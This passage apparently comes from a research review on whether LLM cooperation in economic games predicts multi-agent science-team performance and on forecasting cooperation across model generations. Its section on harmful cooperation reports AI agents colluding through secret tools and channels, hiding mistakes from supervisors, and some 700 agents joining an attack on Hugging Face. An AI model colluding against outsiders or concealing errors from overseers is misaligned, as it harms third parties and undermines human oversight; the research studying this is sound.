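If models that cooperate in games also work well in teams, the differences between games and real work matter less. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested this with 41 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first played six games in two groups of five copies. Then four teams of two or three copies analyzed an artificial dataset and wrote a scientific report, sharing one computing budget. An AI judge scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness in 17,388 runs.

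The table shows how much a report's score (0 to 100) differed for models that were one standard deviation higher on each game behavior. The analysis holds the other games, benchmark scores and model size constant.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| More taken from a commons | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (unclear) |
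| More taken from a commons with punishment | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| More given to the group in a public goods game | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |
| More withdrawn for team production | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that game behavior predicts teamwork even after they account for general ability, but the table doesn't support a simple version of that claim. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, while models that took more from the commons wrote higher-quality ones. Cooperation in a game seems to help with some parts of the work and hurt others, so a user couldn't choose a model by a single score.

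The two commons results also look unstable. The games are nearly the same, yet they predict enormous changes in quality in opposite directions. This often happens when two predictors are so similar that a regression can't separate their effects. The prediction equation also has no term for other differences between models, so it treats thousands of runs from 41 models as independent, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

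The team production game has the most consistent result, but its meaning is unclear. Agents withdraw resources to do good work, and everyone does best when each agent withdraws 6 units. Withdrawing less makes the team fail, and withdrawing more is wasteful. A model with a high average withdrawal could therefore be contributing what the team needs or taking too much.

Kumar and colleagues report associations and don't claim that cooperative dispositions caused the better reports. They also tried to change behavior directly by asking agents to think about what others believe and intend. This moved agents closer to the best group outcome in the games, but in the science task it made reports only slightly more complete and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. An intervention that works in games may therefore do little for a real team.

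In the games themselves, a model ten times larger was closer to the best group outcome by about 5% or 6% of the distance from the selfish equilibrium. The typical difference between model families was larger, at about 8%. Even if the size trend continued, a hundredfold increase in size would close only 10% to 12% of the distance. Models with thinking switched on or trained in were no more selfish than the others, unlike OpenAI's reasoning models in the public goods experiments.

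The science task is closer to real work than a donor game, but it isn't much of a social dilemma. All the agents are working toward a good report, and none gains by letting another team fail. The task is therefore better evidence on whether games predict coordination than on whether they predict restraint when interests conflict.

### Cooperation that harms people

Cooperation among agents, which this report has so far treated as desirable, is undesirable when the agents cooperate against someone outside the group. Sellers who keep their promises to each other can hold prices high, and agents that trust each other can hide a mistake from their supervisor. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of three basic ways a group of AI systems can fail, alongside conflict and failure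 to coordinate.

In such cases, a low cooperation score would be better. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered competing agents a secret tool that the prompt described as unfair. The tool worked only if two agents agreed to use it, so one model that refused could block most of the alliances the others wanted. Replacing that model with a more agreeable one would have made the system less safe.

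A little evidence suggests that more capable models collude less. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a group a secret channel without asking them to collude. Larger models tended to use it to collude less than smaller ones did. The researchers call this pattern exploratory, and it is based on only ten runs per condition.

The inference also depends on why agents cooperate. As Perrault and Wilder explain, an agent that helps its copies because it values the group should keep helping when their interests diverge, whereas one that helps only because they share its goals should stop. The two may look identical in an experiment where everyone wants the same thing. To predict how they would treat a human supervisor, researchers would have to test them in cases where loyalty to the group conflicts with the supervisor's instructions.

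### Forecasting one generation ahead, and further

Forecasting the next version of a model is possible in principle, but it would need results from several earlier versions of the same line, tested under the same conditions, and the trend should hold when the wording changes. In Rehm's experiments, agents approved a law to expel a member 8.3% of the time when the preview named the member and 54.7% when the expulsion would happen later. If a change to the ballot can shift approval by 46 points, a 10-point difference between two generations is weak evidence of a trend.

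Researchers also need to check the raw answers. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected errors in its own first release. The software had recorded default values as if models had chosen them, and one striking result came from a zero that the analysis had inserted. Such errors are especially likely with reasoning models, which can reach their output limit before they answer. Such a bug could easily make reasoning models look more or less cooperative than chat models. The paper also found that scores didn't consistently rise or fall from one model version to the next, and it recommends testing each new model release.

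The best evidence would be a record of registered predictions that came true and were more accurate than assuming the next model will behave like the last one. If each direction of change were equally likely, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of guessing it correctly five times in a row. Five correct predictions would therefore justify some confidence in a sixth for the same line of models and the same kind of game.

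Longer forecasts are less reliable because errors accumulate. Suppose each generation adds a typical error of 20 points, as the jumps between Affonso's larger models suggest. If these errors are independent, the typical error after four generations is 20 × √4 = 40 points. Extending the trend in Google's Flash models in a straight line fails even sooner, giving an impossible cooperation rate of 105% after two generations.

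Longer forecasts depend more on why cooperation changed. A rise that comes from competence will stop once more competence no longer helps, one from post-training can reverse when a developer changes its methods, and one from contracts will last only where contracts exist. Perrault and Wilder also expect developers to give future agents more stable dispositions, because agents that work independently for long periods need them. This could make experiments on those agents more informative, but the agents would also differ in kind from the easily swayed models that researchers have tested so far.

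Researchers could test a long-range forecasting method on existing models before applying it to future ones. They could fit it to models released by the end of 2024, predict how the models of 2026 play under several sets of rules, and compare the predictions with the results. A useful method would have to predict both that newer models defect more in one-round games and that they make better use of contracts.
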